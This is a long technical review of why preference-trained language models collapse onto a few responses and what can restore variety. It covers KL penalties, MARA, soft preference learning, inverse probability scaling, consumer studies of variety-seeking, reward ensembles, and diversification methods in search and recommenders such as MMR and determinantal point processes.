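Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method 15% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. With a weak penalty, the best policy uses the first method about 94% of the time and the second about 6%. The second method has become more common, but the first is still used fifteen times as often. Lowering β further removes the remaining errors without changing this ratio.

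A learned reward can widen the gap further. For example, if annotators favour typical text, the response that was already more likely may also score higher.

When the rarer response has the higher reward, the two factors work against each other. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy over 100 tokens, in which one good token had a reward of 0.75 and a probability of about 1.7% under the reference model, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a probability of about 0.26%. The formula makes the two equally likely at β = 0.13, and in the simulation the more likely of the two changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. So β mostly determines which token dominates, and only one exact value makes them equally likely. With many good responses, there may be no value that makes them all equally likely.

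### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns models that score the steps of a solution, uses the same formula to conclude the opposite, that a policy trained with a KL penalty "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". If the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the best policy, because the exponential factor is never zero. The paper makes the same claim about a policy trained with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability evenly.

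The mathematics is correct, and the worked numbers match it. With a 60% preference and β = 0.1, the plain name keeps a probability of 1.7%, so two draws from this policy differ only 3.4% of the time, and five draws include the plain name only 8% of the time. With an 80% preference, the less popular response has a probability of about one in a million, and a user would need about 730,000 draws for an even chance of seeing it.

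The disagreement is about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, which is much closer to what a user would notice. Guaranteeing a nonzero probability also does little for training, since a response with a one-in-a-million chance will hardly ever be sampled, and rewards can't make it more common unless it is. An entropy bonus has the same weakness. Used alone with weight η, it makes probabilities proportional to exp(r/η), so a small η also turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

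### Reversing the KL penalty

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which is an average over the policy's own responses. The forward KL divergence instead averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses, so it becomes very large if the policy almost never produces something that the reference model often produces. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering", and some researchers have recommended forward KL to preserve variety.

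GX-Chen and colleagues trace these descriptions to models that are too simple for the distribution they have to fit. When a single bell curve must approximate a distribution with two peaks, reverse KL places it over one peak, while forward KL stretches it across both. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks under either divergence. As a penalty on reward, moreover, forward KL leads to a different best policy:

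π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference model's odds unchanged.

In the 60/40 example with β at 0.1, forward KL gives the pun 89%, compared with 98.3% under reverse KL. With β at 0.01, forward KL gives the pun 98.8%, so the plain name still appears about once in 80 draws, while under reverse KL its chance is less than one in 10¹⁷. The direction of the penalty therefore makes a large difference to how rare the less popular response becomes, although neither direction keeps the two names balanced.

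The 2025 paper's abstract treated the direction of the penalty as less important than other factors, mainly the penalty's strength and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities. The ICLR version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), lists the type of penalty alongside those factors. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the type of penalty is an overlooked but key factor in preserving variety. Li and colleagues used other divergences to penalise departures from the initial policy, calculating the penalty with samples from that policy. On mathematics and database queries, this improved both the success rate of single attempts and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

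### Paying separately for variety

A KL penalty charges the policy for text that the reference model finds improbable, and it also rewards the policy for spreading its probability. Both effects have the same weight, β, so a developer who lowers β to get more reward also reduces the incentive for variety. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in a method they call Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which maximises

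average of r(y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy produces text that the reference model finds improbable. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. For two responses, the best policy's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α).

With an even reference model and β at 0.1, a 60% preference for the pun makes the policy produce it 88% of the time when α is 0.2. When α is 1, the policy matches the raters and produces it 60% of the time. SPL also flattens the reference model's own odds. At α = 0.2, it reduces the odds between two correct solutions from 15:1 to about 4:1, which lowering β could never do. But the flattening applies to all improbable text, including nonsense, so suppressing bad responses depends more on the reward.

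The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole responses. An ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, and one odd token can derail the rest of the text. A temperature for whole responses keeps them in the same order of probability, so the best ones remain the most likely. Slocum and colleagues illustrate this with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. A model trained with DPO kept writing about Dr. Amelia. An ordinary temperature of 1.4 gave more variety but also strings of non-words, while SPL with a ratio of 2 varied the stories with much less damage to the text.

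For a larger test, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences. They generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared three measures of variety with three of quality. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with an ordinary temperature in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it also beat DPO with the other sampling methods they tried. Two of the variety measures relied on ratings by GPT-4o mini, which sometimes rated incoherent text as less diverse.

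They also trained a related 7-billion-parameter model and let it attempt mathematical problems up to 128 times each. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems in a set of grade-school exercises, SPL beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. This is partly because between 30% and 40% of the solutions in 128 attempts duplicated earlier ones, and repeating a wrong solution can't help.

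In practice, SPL worked best with α between β and 1, which stops short of matching the raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be the reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference data, and much of that disagreement may be error rather than taste. A policy should amplify the majority when the other raters have misread the question, but not when people like different café names. The fitted scores don't show which case applies.

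### Raising the rewards of rare good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the KL penalty as it is and change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold τ for a good response. Among the good responses in a training batch, it picks as an anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most probable. Every good response y then receives the reward

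r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

and the rest keep their original rewards. The added term exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so every good response has the same probability under the best policy. The change in reward can be tiny. For two correct solutions with odds of 15 to 1, the rarer one needs a bonus of 0.27 when β is 0.1 and only 0.0027 when β is 0.001.

In the simplest experiment with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either number. With ordinary training, repeated at several values of β, the model settled on a single number in every run but one. With MARA, many runs stayed close to an even split.

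They also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward. They compared against GRPO and RLOO, reinforcement learning methods that score each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

| Training | Distinct kinds in ten responses | Reward from a separate model | Variety by embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.01 | 1.17 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 1.32 | 0.193 |
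| RLOO | 3.88 | 1.28 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 1.45 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 1.60 | 0.193 |

MARA did best on quality, but the evidence that it produced more varied responses is modest. The counts of distinct kinds of response have standard errors of about 0.25, ordinary training had hardly reduced those counts, and the embedding-based measure showed no gain.

The third test used a model that generates candidate drug molecules. On one task, MARA found 6,834 different molecules with a reward above 0.80, while the standard method found 6,569. However, MARA scored lower, 59 against 67, on a measure of how many structurally distinct groups the molecules formed. At two other training settings, MARA found more molecules in some comparisons and fewer in others.

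MARA's design allows more molecules without more groups, because it equalises the probabilities of individual responses, which may be near copies of each other. If 35 wordings of The Daily Grind and 7 wordings of Harbour Coffee all pass the threshold, the best policy gives each wording the same probability, so five sixths of its responses are still The Daily Grind.

### How training itself can narrow a policy

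The formula for the best policy does not fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. It predicts that every run will keep the reference model's odds between the two numbers, but most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, and the rest settled on 2. How training changes the probabilities must also matter.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this movement for a simple policy that chooses directly among outcomes. An outcome is what a response amounts to, such as the idea behind a name, so several responses can lead to the same one. When training follows the gradient of average reward, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

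d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where a is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the policy's current average. Multiplying by p gives common outcomes larger updates. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the more common one pulls ahead.

Suppose a policy initially gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Solving the equation shows that the split between the correct answers moves from 60:40 to 83:17 by the time errors fall to 1%, and to 93:7 by the time they fall to 0.1%. This drift does not itself raise average reward, since every split between the correct answers earns the same.

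Sinha and colleagues' equation implies that the odds grow more slowly than the exponential rate they claim, because the advantages shrink as errors disappear. It also implies that the collapse isn't inevitable, though they call it so, because the odds don't change if every outcome already earns the same reward. Their proof includes neither entropy bonuses nor KL penalties, although they say the result holds with both, and a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model's odds.

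Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. In practice, they estimate that probability from a group of responses to the same prompt. If 12 of 16 responses suggest The Daily Grind and 4 suggest Harbour Coffee, and all deserve a reward of 1, each Daily Grind receives 1.33 and each Harbour Coffee receives 4. Both ideas then get 16 points in total. The resulting updates are the same as those for maximising

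Σ r(o) · log p(o)

over outcomes o. This is no longer linear in the probabilities, and its best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward.

The tests of the method used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers, and Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google. Each figure is the share of all valid answers that appeared in samples from the trained policy. FlowRL is an existing method designed to match the distribution of rewards.

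| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the puzzles suit the method because a program can check exactly whether two answers are the same. The 43.9% was also the best result from 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap. With groups of four, the method reached only 17.6%, barely above GRPO.

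Another experiment resembles the problem of near copies. On a small grid, 35 routes led to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. Under GRPO, almost every attempt soon went to the goal with 35 routes, even with an entropy bonus. With inverse scaling, the policy visited both goals at similar rates, although it used only a few of the routes to each. To apply this to café names, someone would first have to decide which wordings count as the same idea.

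### What separate scores can achieve

Scoring responses one at a time does not by itself force a policy to narrow. For any desired distribution q, a developer could set

r(y) = β · log(q(y) / π_ref(y))

and q would be the best policy under the KL penalty. Suppose a user wants each US state 2% of the time, while the reference model gives California 20% of the time and Wyoming 0.1%. With β at 0.1, rewards of −0.23 for California and 0.30 for Wyoming would correct this. MARA works in a similar way. Once the threshold and anchor are fixed, its reward depends on one response alone.

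The narrowing that GX-Chen and Slocum describe therefore comes from combining ordinary quality scores with a weak KL penalty. Scoring responses one at a time can correct it, but the scores then no longer measure quality, since Wyoming gets a higher score than California without being a better answer. The developer must also decide in advance how common each response should be, and recalculate the scores whenever β or the reference model changes.

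Without a KL penalty, fixed scores for individual responses can't make a spread of responses earn a higher average reward than the best single response. Average reward is linear in the probabilities of the responses, so a spread can at most tie, and training can then drift towards one response. Inverse probability scaling avoids this problem because its rewards change as the policy changes. The developer has to look at a group of responses to calculate them.

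Even a policy with the right proportions doesn't resolve the contradiction over the four café names. No reward, whether for single responses or for groups, can stop independent draws from repeating. If a policy gives each of two equally good ideas half the time, half the owners who ask twice will get the same idea both times.

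## What people prefer when they judge one response, a pair, or a set

A developer who wants to reward variety has to know how much of it people want. Reward models learn from people who rated one response or picked the better of two. Those judgments show how much people disagree and what kinds of text they favour, but not how much they value a set. Some of the best evidence on sets comes from consumer research in which people chose several snacks or songs at once.

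### Twenty-five opinions of each response

Preference datasets often have only about three labels per item, too few to tell a real split of opinion from one unusual label. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 per item for *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, their collection of requests that people had made to chatbots, and had 25 people rate each of 15 responses per request from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare the responses in each of ten pairs per request, for another 12,500 judgments.

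The annotators often disagreed. On some pairs, their votes spread almost evenly over all the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

Jiang and colleagues then checked how well automatic scores tracked the average human rating. They used the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the responses, the scores of six highly ranked reward models, and the ratings of four models prompted to act as judges. All three kinds of score correlated less well with human ratings when they kept only responses of similar quality, or only responses that divided the annotators.

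Some researchers conclude that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally, so training favours one response over another for no good reason.

But a fall in correlation is weak evidence for this, because correlation falls whenever the responses differ less in quality. Suppose the true quality of the responses and a reward model's errors both have a variance of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. If the variance in quality is only 0.25 and the errors stay the same, the correlation is 0.45. Divisive responses raise a similar problem, because a response that gets many 1s and many 5s has an average near the middle of the scale, and that average is also less certain.

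The measure of disagreement for pairs has another flaw. It is 1 minus the share of votes for the more popular response, with each tie counted as half a vote. If all 25 annotators call two responses equally good, the measure reaches its maximum of 0.5, so the pairs with the most "disagreement" can include some on which everyone agreed. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of choosing the subsets, but any method that picks out similar responses also shrinks the differences between them. A more direct test would measure how far apart the reward models score responses with the same average human rating.

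Disagreement among users matters more for slates. Suppose half the users rate one response 5 and the rest rate it 1, while a second response splits them the opposite way. Each response averages 3, but a slate of the two gives every user a response they rate 5.

However, nobody in the study judged a set. If the same people rated all 15 responses to a request, a researcher could work out how many of those people would find a favourite in each of the 3,003 possible sets of five. But the researcher would still have to assume that a set is only as good as the best response in it. The ratings couldn't show whether someone who gives two similar metaphors a 5 would want to see both.

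### A preference for typical text

Annotators may also share a taste that works against variety. Zhang and colleagues argue that people favour typical text, meaning text that is familiar and predictable. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before, and that statements which are easy to process seem truer. They write the reward of a response as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

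where r_true is the response's real usefulness, and the base model's probability, π_ref, stands in for typicality. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect comparisons.) If α is above 0, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset of single responses that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the response that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied a response's odds of being the more helpful one by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. Using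 all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

They also sampled 2,500 preference pairs from each of four other datasets and scored them with five base models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker support, because the comparison did not control for correctness and GPT-4 rather than people had labelled one dataset.

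Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A correct answer that is clumsy or badly organised can be both unhelpful and improbable, so part of the measured weight may reflect real merit.

The step from this bias to mode collapse uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which π_ref(y) is multiplied by exp(r(y)/β). Putting in the biased reward gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)) / β)

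Since exp((α/β) · log π_ref) is π_ref to the power α/β, this becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y) / β)

For two equally useful responses, the best policy therefore raises the reference model's odds of one over the other to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power would be 6.7, and odds of 2 to 1 would become 104 to 1.

That calculation is wrong because the two αs are in different units. Zhang and colleagues fitted their α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total log-probability of the response. For a response of n tokens, the average is the total divided by n, so the power should be 1 + α/(βn).

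| Length of both responses | Power | What odds of 2 to 1 become |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 2.43 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 2.1 to 1 |

The first row also assumes that a weight estimated from chatbot answers applies to something as short as a café name. When the two responses differ in length, no single power describes the change in odds.

The bias could still considerably narrow what a policy writes. Suppose the reference model writes two kinds of story equally often. One kind uses stock phrases, and its tokens are on average more probable by one standard deviation of the HelpSteer differences. If readers enjoy both kinds equally, the typicality bonus gives the stock kind about 0.35 more points of reward. With β at 0.1, the best policy then writes the stock kind about 33 times as often as the other. So typicality may well act as a tie-breaker, as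 Zhang and colleagues argue, but their measured weights don't give the exponent in their formula.

### Better stories that are more alike

Responses that readers like individually can still make a dull collection. The best-known demonstration is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it found that help from AI can raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar to each other. Skobelev, Fithian and Han also describe two other 2024 studies with related results. Padmakumar and He found that essays co-written with InstructGPT had less varied content. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ChatGPT users produced more ideas, in more detail, than users of another creativity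 tool, but that the ideas varied less between users.

Skobelev and colleagues tested whether such sameness is inherent in language models. They measured how often two answers to the same survey question match, and divided the rate for a model's answers by the rate for people's. A ratio of 2 means that the model's answers contain half as many effective choices as people's do. Three of the four small models they tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four had ratios close to 1 on three large surveys. The models were imitating survey respondents, so this doesn't show that writers helped by such a model would produce more varied stories.

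*The Basic B\*\*\* Effect*, a 2025 paper, concludes that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when they use agents such as ChatGPT to choose for them. In one of its studies, ChatGPT received a person's gender, ten Facebook pages and a summary of the person's status updates, and then picked which of two other pages that person would rather follow. Each pick may suit the person reasonably well, and the loss of diversity is visible only in a comparison of many people's choices.

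Other researchers have shown people several model responses together, but asked how varied they were rather than how good. In *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025), five native English speakers read sets of five replies to a conversation and counted how many differed in meaning, how many differed in wording, and how many made sense in context. In *Diverse, not Short* (2025), annotators read two pieces of creative writing and picked the more diverse one. These tasks can confirm that an automatic measure of variety matches what people notice. They don't show which set people prefer, since a café owner could agree that one list of names is more varied and still prefer the other.

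### Choosing several things at once

In an experiment from *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (Simonson, 1990), people chose three snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day.

Read and Loewenstein (1995) report those figures in *Diversification Bias*. They repeated the experiment with 378 students, who chose from six snacks, including Snickers bars, peanuts and tortilla chips, and received one a week for three weeks.

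| How the students chose | Same snack three times | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each week | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| One each week, with reminders of earlier choices | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| All three in advance | 18% | 38% | 45% |
| All three in advance, after tasting every snack | 17% | 38% | 46% |

The extra conditions tested three possible explanations for the difference. One condition let students taste the snacks first, in case they were choosing a mixture because they were unsure what they liked and wanted to avoid getting three bad snacks. Tasting made no difference. Students who knew they would get samples of everything right after choosing didn't need to choose variety to learn about the options, but they still wanted about as much of it. Reminding students who chose weekly of their earlier choices, in case they wanted variety but had lost track, didn't significantly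 increase the variety they chose.

Read and Loewenstein favour two other explanations. One is that people underestimate how quickly their appetite for something will return. If students imagine they will still be tired of Snickers a week later, we would expect them to put another snack between two Snickers bars. Among students who chose two kinds in advance, 65% used that order, compared with 28% of those who chose weekly.

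They also tried to make the gap between snacks more noticeable by asking some students about three consecutive days before three consecutive weeks. When the choices were hypothetical, students asked about days first wanted an average of 1.90 kinds of snack over the three weeks, and students asked about weeks first wanted 2.17. With real snacks, the averages were 2.00 and 2.29, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

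The other explanation is that people apply a rule of thumb, "take some of each", whenever they see several choices as a package. To test it, Read and Loewenstein offered children two kinds of chocolate bar on Halloween. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each. Of 25 children who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, only 12 ended up with one of each. Both groups had two bars within about a minute, so the difference can't be explained by children wrongly predicting what they would want next week.

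Shoppers show a similar pattern, though not for every attribute. In *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference for Variety*, Simonson and Winer (1992) found in supermarket records that people who bought more yoghurts at once were more likely to try unusual flavours, but also more likely to stay with their regular brands.

### Can people be wrong about the variety they want?

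Read and Loewenstein asked the students, on the days they received the snacks they had chosen in advance, whether they would rather have something else. Of the 37 students who changed their minds at least once, 31 changed toward less variety. With six snacks on offer, random changes would more often have increased variety.

*Which Is Better* (Read, Antonides and colleagues, 2001) reports later experiments that also measured enjoyment. In one, people chose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. Those who chose both at once were more likely to pick a varied pair than those who chose one at a time, but listeners liked the low-variety pairs most. In another, people chose among three gambles with different average winnings. Those who chose several gambles at once took far more of the poor ones and enjoyed the results less.

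This is a serious objection to training on comparisons between sets. A labeller comparing two lists of café names may pick the more varied one by the same rule of thumb the children used on Halloween. A reward model would learn the rule, and the policy would then produce more variety than users enjoy.

The objection is weaker for a slate than for a week's snacks, because a student who chose three different snacks had to eat all three. The café owner uses only one name, so the owner loses very little if something different replaces a near copy. Bedtime stories are more like the snacks, since the family hears every one.

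How much variety people want also depends on timing. *Is variety the spice of life* gives the example of a favourite food, which would soon become tiresome as the starter, main course and dessert of one meal, but not if the three servings were spread over a month. People misjudge how much variety they will want partly because they treat servings spread over time as if they came together. This error doesn't arise when someone reads a slate, because they see all the responses at once.

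Another difference is that the students were choosing for themselves, while a developer is choosing for strangers. Read and Loewenstein think people buy too much variety for others as well. They describe a party host who bought several brands of beer, including her own favourite. The guests soon finished her favourite and left the rest, and they remark that she should have bought only that brand. But this advice works only because her guests shared her taste. The Infinity-Chat annotators often disagreed about which response was better, and a developer who offers only the most popular one can't find out who would have preferred another.

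The choice made at the last moment is not always the right one, either. Read and Loewenstein concede that choosing things together is usually better, since it lets people match a tie to a jacket or avoid clams in two courses of a meal. It can also help people stick to a varied diet. The Halloween experiment did not measure which children enjoyed their chocolate more, so it shows that the presentation changed the choice, but not which choice was mistaken.

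None of these replies rules out the rule of thumb itself, which could affect labellers even when a slate has no delay and the user needs only one item. Researchers could test for it by having some people compare two slates and others use one of them. If the slates people prefer when comparing are not the ones whose users are happiest with the response they chose, the labels favour variety that users don't want.

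### Turning disagreement into a slate

A slate can also represent different people's tastes, whether or not any one person wants variety. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models, called an ensemble, in place of one. Each has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses to a prompt,

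Σ wⱼ · [1 if rⱼ(y₁) > rⱼ(y₂), otherwise 0] = share of annotators who prefer y₁ to y₂

If 60% of people prefer a punning name to a plain one, a reward model that favours the pun could have a weight of 0.6 and one that favours the plain name a weight of 0.4. A developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model. An application can show one response from every policy as a slate, let the user pick a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights.

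A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict the 60:40 split, but a policy trained on its scores with a weak KL penalty nearly always gives the pun. With two policies, one can consistently give the pun while the second gives the other name, so the slate still contains both.

An ensemble with one reward model per annotator could match every annotator, but it would be impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that if some error is acceptable, the number of reward models needed depends on how much error is allowed, not on the number of annotators. Halving the allowed mean squared error at most roughly doubles the number needed. They also prove that a developer can drop the reward models with the most extreme views with only a limited loss of calibration. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so their practical method adds one reward model at a time,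 training each on the remaining errors and then adjusting all the weights.

They tested the method on four datasets with several votes per pair, using reward models built from Llama 3 8B. In many cases, an ensemble of two to four reward models predicted the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that must declare one response the winner. The gains levelled off at about six models. A single model of that kind is easy to beat, because it must predict a share of 100% or 0%, which gives a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60:40 split. A single Bradley-Terry model would have been harder to beat because it predicts probabilities. A separate test found that the reward models in each ensemble ranked responses differently, which is necessary for a useful slate.

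The votes were also noisy because few annotators judged each pair, an average of 3.5 in HelpSteer2 and 4 in MultiPref. When a population is evenly divided, four randomly chosen people will all agree one time in eight. In a third dataset, PersonalLLM, the votes came from models' scores rather than from people.

Even perfect calibration doesn't determine the right slate. In the earlier example of three names, labellers spread evenly over all six rankings split 50:50 on every pair. Two equally weighted reward models, one ranking the names a, b, c and the other c, b, a, match those splits exactly. But their slate of a and c leaves out b, the favourite of a third of the labellers. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show how often people would choose each response from a larger set. To learn that, developers would have to collect rankings or ask people to pick the best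 of several responses.

The method can also produce near copies. Suppose all the labellers prefer both Daily Grind names to both Harbour names, but 60% like The Daily Grind best and 40% like Daily Grind Coffee best. In a calibrated ensemble, some reward models could rank the first name highest and others the second, so the slate would contain both. It would accurately represent the labellers' disagreement, but an owner who wanted two different ideas would get only one.

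## How search engines and recommenders choose a whole list

Designers of search engines dealt with repetitive lists long before anyone trained a chatbot on human preferences. A search engine typically scores each document for relevance to the query, and a recommender predicts the chance that the user will click on each video or book. The simplest way to make a list is to sort by these numbers and show the top ten.

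Sorting documents by relevance score fills the list with near duplicates because scoring each document separately gives similar documents similar scores. Suppose someone searches for news of a flood, and the best match is a news agency's report that thirty newspapers have printed with small changes. The copies all score about the same, so they rank above an article on insurance claims that scores slightly lower, and the first ten results are all the same story. More accurate relevance scores wouldn't help, since the copies are equally relevant.

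### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, thought sorting appropriate when few documents are relevant or the searcher needs to find nearly all of them. For large collections full of repetition, they proposed building the list one document at a time and subtracting something for repetition. Their rule, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), gives each remaining document D the score

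λ · Sim₁(D, Q) − (1 − λ) · max of Sim₂(D, D′) over D′ in S

Here Q is the query and S is the list so far. Sim₁ measures relevance, Sim₂ measures how alike two documents are, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The program adds the document with the highest score to S, then rescores the rest.

Suppose the flood search finds three articles. A and A′ are two newspapers' versions of the agency report, each with a relevance of 1, and B is the insurance article, with a relevance of 0.7. A and A′ have a similarity of 0.95, and B has a similarity of 0.1 to both. The program puts A first. With λ at 0.7, the scores for second place are

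- A′: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.415
- B: 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46

So the insurance article comes second. It would for any λ below about 0.74, but at 0.9 the copy would win by 0.805 to 0.62. If the list had started with B instead, A′ would have scored 0.67. The same article can therefore score well on one list and badly on another. This isn't possible when each article is scored separately, which is why separate scores could not represent the café owner's preferences.

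Carbonell and Goldstein had five undergraduates search with MMR and with an ordinary ranking, without knowing how either one ordered the documents. Most preferred MMR, and four of the five chose it for a final task. But they preferred the ordinary ranking once they had found the right area and wanted related documents. Five people are too few to establish much about searchers in general, but the result suggests that one person may want different amounts of variety at different stages of a search. Carbonell and Goldstein recommend starting with λ at about 0.3 and raising it to about 0.7 after refining the query.

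They also used MMR to pick sentences for summaries. Assessors marked which sentences in a set of news articles were relevant, and the share of relevant sentences did not differ significantly between summaries made with λ at 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Adding variety apparently reduced relevance only slightly, although the comparison covered at most 23 articles. The measure also could not show a benefit from variety, because a sentence that repeats an earlier one still counts as relevant.

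MMR penalizes each candidate only for its similarity to the closest item already chosen. Suppose the list contains one article about flood damage and another about the rescue, and a third article summarizes both. The third adds nothing new, but it is only partly similar to either of the others, so it gets a much smaller penalty than a duplicate would.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) can catch this kind of repetition because it gives a value to the whole set. Each item i has a quality qᵢ and a vector of length 1, a list of numbers that represents its content as a direction in space. The similarity sᵢⱼ of two items is the product of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The developer fills a square table with the entries

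Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ · qⱼ · sᵢⱼ

and the value of a set is the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to its members. For two items, this is

q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

The two copies of the agency report each have a quality of 1 and their similarity is 0.95, so the pair has a value of 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.9025), or about 0.10. The report and the insurance article have qualities of 1 and 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1, so that pair has a value of 1 × 0.49 × 0.99, or about 0.49. A DPP is a probability distribution that gives each set a chance of being drawn proportional to its value, so the mixed pair is about five times as likely as the copies. The copies would have the higher value only if the insurance article's quality fell below about 0.31.

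Geometrically, if each item is an arrow whose length is its quality, the determinant for a pair is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two arrows span, and for three items it is the squared volume of a box. Near copies point in almost the same direction, so they span little area or volume. In the example of the condensed article, suppose the damage and rescue articles are at right angles and the third lies midway between them, with a similarity of 0.71 to each. All three arrows then lie in one plane, so the box has no volume and the set is worth 0. MMR with λ at 0.7 would subtract only 0.21 from the third article's score.

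A developer can draw a set at random from the DPP or use greedy selection to look for the set with the highest determinant. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, but adding an item can lower it, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection does not generally hold.

YouTube used a DPP to reorder recommendations on its homepage. In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) criticised the usual hand-written rules for variety as poor models of how much variety users want. They found that replacing these rules with a DPP substantially increased short- and long-term engagement. In *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) point out that YouTube's program chose sets by the greedy method rather than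 at random, so a new user would always get the same first list.

Reordering can only work with the items that an earlier stage has retrieved. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pinterest therefore diversified both the retrieval of candidates and the final ranking, using a DPP for the ranking, partly to show a range of skin tones in the results. Variety rose significantly in production, and the effect on measures of usefulness ranged from neutral to positive.

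### Matching a user's proportions

MMR and DPPs favor items that differ from each other. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) instead proposes matching the mix of genres in the list to the mix in the user's history. If a user has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, a calibrated list is about 70% romance and 30% action.

A recommender that maximises accuracy can easily miss this target. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user's next film will be a romance and a 30% chance that it will be an action film, and the site has 100 equally likely titles of each genre. Each romance then has a 0.7% chance of being the next film, and each action film has a 0.3% chance. The ten most likely titles are all romances, and a list of them has a 7% chance of including the next film. A list of seven romances and three action films has only a 5.8% chance. As with average reward, when the program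 fills every place by the same score, a small advantage per item is enough to give one genre the whole list.

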